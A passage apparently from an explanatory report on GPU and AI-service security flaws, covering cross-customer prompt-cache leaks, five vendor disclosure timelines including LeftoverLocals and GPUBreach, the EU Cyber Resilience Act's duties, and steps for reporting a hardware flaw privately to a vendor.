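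The serving software's developers and the company running the service therefore have to make the repair. The developers can add the customer's identity to the key that the software uses to look up stored results, so that each customer matches only their own text. The company has to turn this on and accept that it will reuse fewer stored results.

The service can still avoid reprocessing part of each prompt. If a prompt has 1,500 tokens of the operator's instructions and 500 tokens from the customer, the service can share the processed instructions among customers and keep each customer's text separate. This avoids three quarters of the prompt processing, and a fast reply reveals only that the service uses its own instructions.

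Researchers at Stanford University reported in 2025 that seven commercial services, including OpenAI's, had shared prompt caches between customers. Several of the companies changed this after the researchers told them, and none needed a new chip to do so. NVIDIA develops serving software as well as chips, and if the flaw is in its serving software, it has to repair it as the software's developer rather than as the chip's maker.

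### Five disclosures

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and agree to an embargo, meaning that neither side will publish before a set date. The table compares five cases.

| Flaw | Vendor learned of it | Public | Vendor's response | What owners of existing cards got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | 2018 | 2018 | NVIDIA rated it 2.2 out of 10 | Driver that restricts the counters, February 2019 |
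| LeftoverLocals | September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | AMD rated it medium | Optional clearing mode from AMD, starting in May 2024 |
| Behind Bars | 30 June 2025 | Embargo lifted on 13 October 2025 | NVIDIA said that Blackwell isolates better | No repair reported |
| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | April 2026 | NVIDIA said it "may update" its notice | Advice |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | 25 August 2026 | NVIDIA issued a new notice | Advice |

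The counter leak that the Riverside researchers found was the easiest to repair. NVIDIA numbered the flaw CVE-2018-6260 and rated its severity low because an attacker needs local access to the machine. Its February 2019 drivers restricted the counters to administrators. The fault was in a software permission, so one update could correct it on cards already in use, except where a tenant could install an older driver.

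LeftoverLocals involved seven GPU vendors, so Trail of Bits reported it on 8 September 2023 through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned. CERT/CC began contacting vendors three days later and set 11 December as the publication date. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report within a week, and NVIDIA replied on 29 September that it was not affected. In November, Trail of Bits postponed publication to 16 January 2024 because vendors had asked for more time.

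The vendors' progress on repairs varied widely by the publication date. Imagination had released a repair in December. Qualcomm had repaired some devices and encouraged users to apply security updates as they became available. Apple first replied on 13 January, three days before publication, confirming that its newest chips had fixes. AMD was still investigating. It has since revised its bulletin at least 11 times, and it released the Linux driver that includes the clearing mode for Radeon cards on 21 May 2025, more than 20 months after the original report.

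NVIDIA acknowledged the Behind Bars report and on 25 July 2025 asked for a three-month embargo, which it lifted 12 days early. Gu and colleagues also told AMD, which has a similar partitioning mode. NVIDIA responded by pointing to stronger isolation in its newer GPUs, which does not help a provider that has already bought H100s.

Lin and colleagues in Toronto reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and then to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They also helped to reproduce the attack and look for mitigations. NVIDIA reportedly replied about its security notice and not the driver, although the driver's faults were the part it could repair with an update. Google paid the group $600, while it sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome. The amount may mean that Google saw little danger to its own services, or only that the faulty product was not Google's.

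In the GPUThor paper, Lin, Qu and colleagues call ECC, which NVIDIA had earlier recommended, "an insecure mitigation for GPUs". They reported their findings to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August before publishing, and released its new notice on 21 August.

According to OSG, the flaw has no CVE number. Many security scanners compare installed software with lists of CVE numbers, so a clean scan does not show that a card is safe. An administrator has to check the GPU model, memory type and ECC setting.

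For the three cases with exact dates, the time from the first report to the end of the embargo was 130, 105 and 118 days. The repairs varied much more, depending on where the flaw was. A permission in the driver took a few months to repair. AMD took between eight months and about two years, depending on the product, to add memory clearing. Flaws in the circuits or the memory cells have had no full repair on existing cards.

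An embargo gives the vendor time to prepare a repair before attackers learn of the flaw, so it helps much less when no repair is possible. For 118 days, operators who followed NVIDIA's public advice relied on a defence that NVIDIA had reason to doubt. The three big cloud companies knew of the flaw and could act quietly, but a university or a small provider could not.

Early publication also helps attackers, and the Toronto group had to do a lot of work to turn the idea into a working attack. For a flaw that no update can repair, the better compromise seems to be to shorten the embargo but withhold the attack code for longer, as the group is doing.

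### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

In all five cases, vendors largely decided for themselves how quickly to act. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets some minimum duties for companies that sell hardware or software there. It covers products that connect to another device or a network, including graphics cards and their drivers.

The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The reports go to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

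These deadlines would probably not have changed any of the five cases. They start only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious party has used the flaw without the system owner's permission, and a laboratory demonstration doesn't count. Nobody has reported such use of these five flaws. The implant that attackers hid in HPE's management controllers would have been a much clearer case of it.

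Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027:

- Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. The support period is normally at least five years.
- They must have a policy for coordinated disclosure and an address for reports.
- A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maker. A GPU vendor would therefore have to pass a memory fault on to the company that made the chips.
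- Products must have a secure default configuration. That may make it harder to ship a card whose memory clearing is off, although the Act ties such requirements to a risk assessment.

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Cards already on the EU market by that date are exempt from these later duties unless somebody substantially modifies them, so the Act won't force a repair of today's RTX A6000s. The Act could matter more for new sales, because a manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators have yet to show whether they will count bit flips in a particular type of memory as such a vulnerability. The Act regulates products, whereas a cloud company that rents out GPU time sells a service. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers the security of cloud providers.

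### Reporting a flaw

Someone who suspects a hardware flaw should first find out which part of the system is at fault, because that determines who can repair it.

| Where the flaw is | Example | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory cells | Bit flips in GDDR6 | Memory maker and GPU vendor, in new products |
| Circuits that tenants share | Memory barriers that cross MIG instances | GPU vendor, often only in new products |
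| Firmware or driver | Local memory that keeps old data | GPU vendor, sometimes the operating system's maker |
| Server's management controller | Firmware that accepts unsigned changes | Server maker |
| Serving software | Prompt cache shared between customers | The software's developers |
| Settings | ECC turned off | Operator |

In the steps below, the example is a university administrator who runs a canary test between two ordinary accounts and finds the first account's value in the second.

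1. **Find the layer.** The administrator changes one thing at a time and repeats the test. If the value still appears through a different programming interface, the fault is probably not in that interface's library. If it disappears with the newest driver, the repair already exists. If it disappears when AMD's clearing mode is on, the fault was in the settings. A leak that persists with every driver version suggests the firmware or the hardware. The tests should use only the administrator's own accounts, data and machines.

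2. **Check the promise.** The vendor's documentation may say that the mode in use doesn't isolate tenants. In that case the vendor will probably close the report as expected behaviour, and the operator should change the mode. Reports can fail even when the researchers think a promise exists. NVIDIA decided that the TLB leak between virtual GPUs was not a bug, and that the page counters on the GH200 were not a security issue.

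3. **Tell the vendor privately.** NVIDIA's *Report a Security Vulnerability* asks people to use a web form or an encrypted email to its product security team, and never a public post on GitHub. If the machine is rented, the provider should hear at the same time, since it can move tenants or change settings while the vendor works on a repair. A maker with a similar design may need to know as well.

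4. **Send enough to reproduce it.** NVIDIA asks for the product and driver version, the type of flaw, instructions, a working demonstration and the possible effect. The administrator would therefore give the card's exact model, the driver and operating-system versions, the settings, how many runs found the value and how many did not, and what a real attacker could read. It also helps to list what made the leak stop.

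5. **Agree on a date in writing.** The report should propose a publication date and ask for interim advice that operators can follow before then. Researchers should read the terms of the channel they use before sending anything. NVIDIA also has a disclosure scheme on the platform Intigriti, which covers GPUs but forbids participants to publish without its written permission. That could leave a researcher unable to warn anyone about a flaw that NVIDIA declines to repair. The instructions for its product security team don't include that condition.

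6. **Bring in a coordinator when the vendor is not enough.** CERT/CC is useful if several vendors have the same flaw, if a vendor doesn't answer, or if the two sides can't agree on a date. It can't force a company to reply, as Apple's long silence showed. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act also lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily to a designated national security team.

Money is a poor reason to choose one channel over another. The Intigriti disclosure scheme pays nothing, and NVIDIA's paid scheme, which offers $150 to $15,000, covers parts of the Container Toolkit and the CUDA Toolkit but not GPU hardware or firmware. The Intigriti scheme also excludes denial-of-service attacks and attacks that need physical access, so a report on bit flips should explain how they expose or change data, not only that they crash the card.

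Companies that develop AI models also run bug bounties, mostly for their own services. Their rules on other companies' hardware vary and can change, so a researcher should ask before testing. Google, which also develops AI models, paid a bounty for GPUBreach, so a flaw in another company's GPU is not always excluded.

While the vendor works on a repair, the university can run one tenant at a time on the card and clear the memory between tenants. The administrator can also warn users that the shared card is unsuitable for confidential work. The warning doesn't reveal how the leak works, so it doesn't have to wait for the embargo to end.
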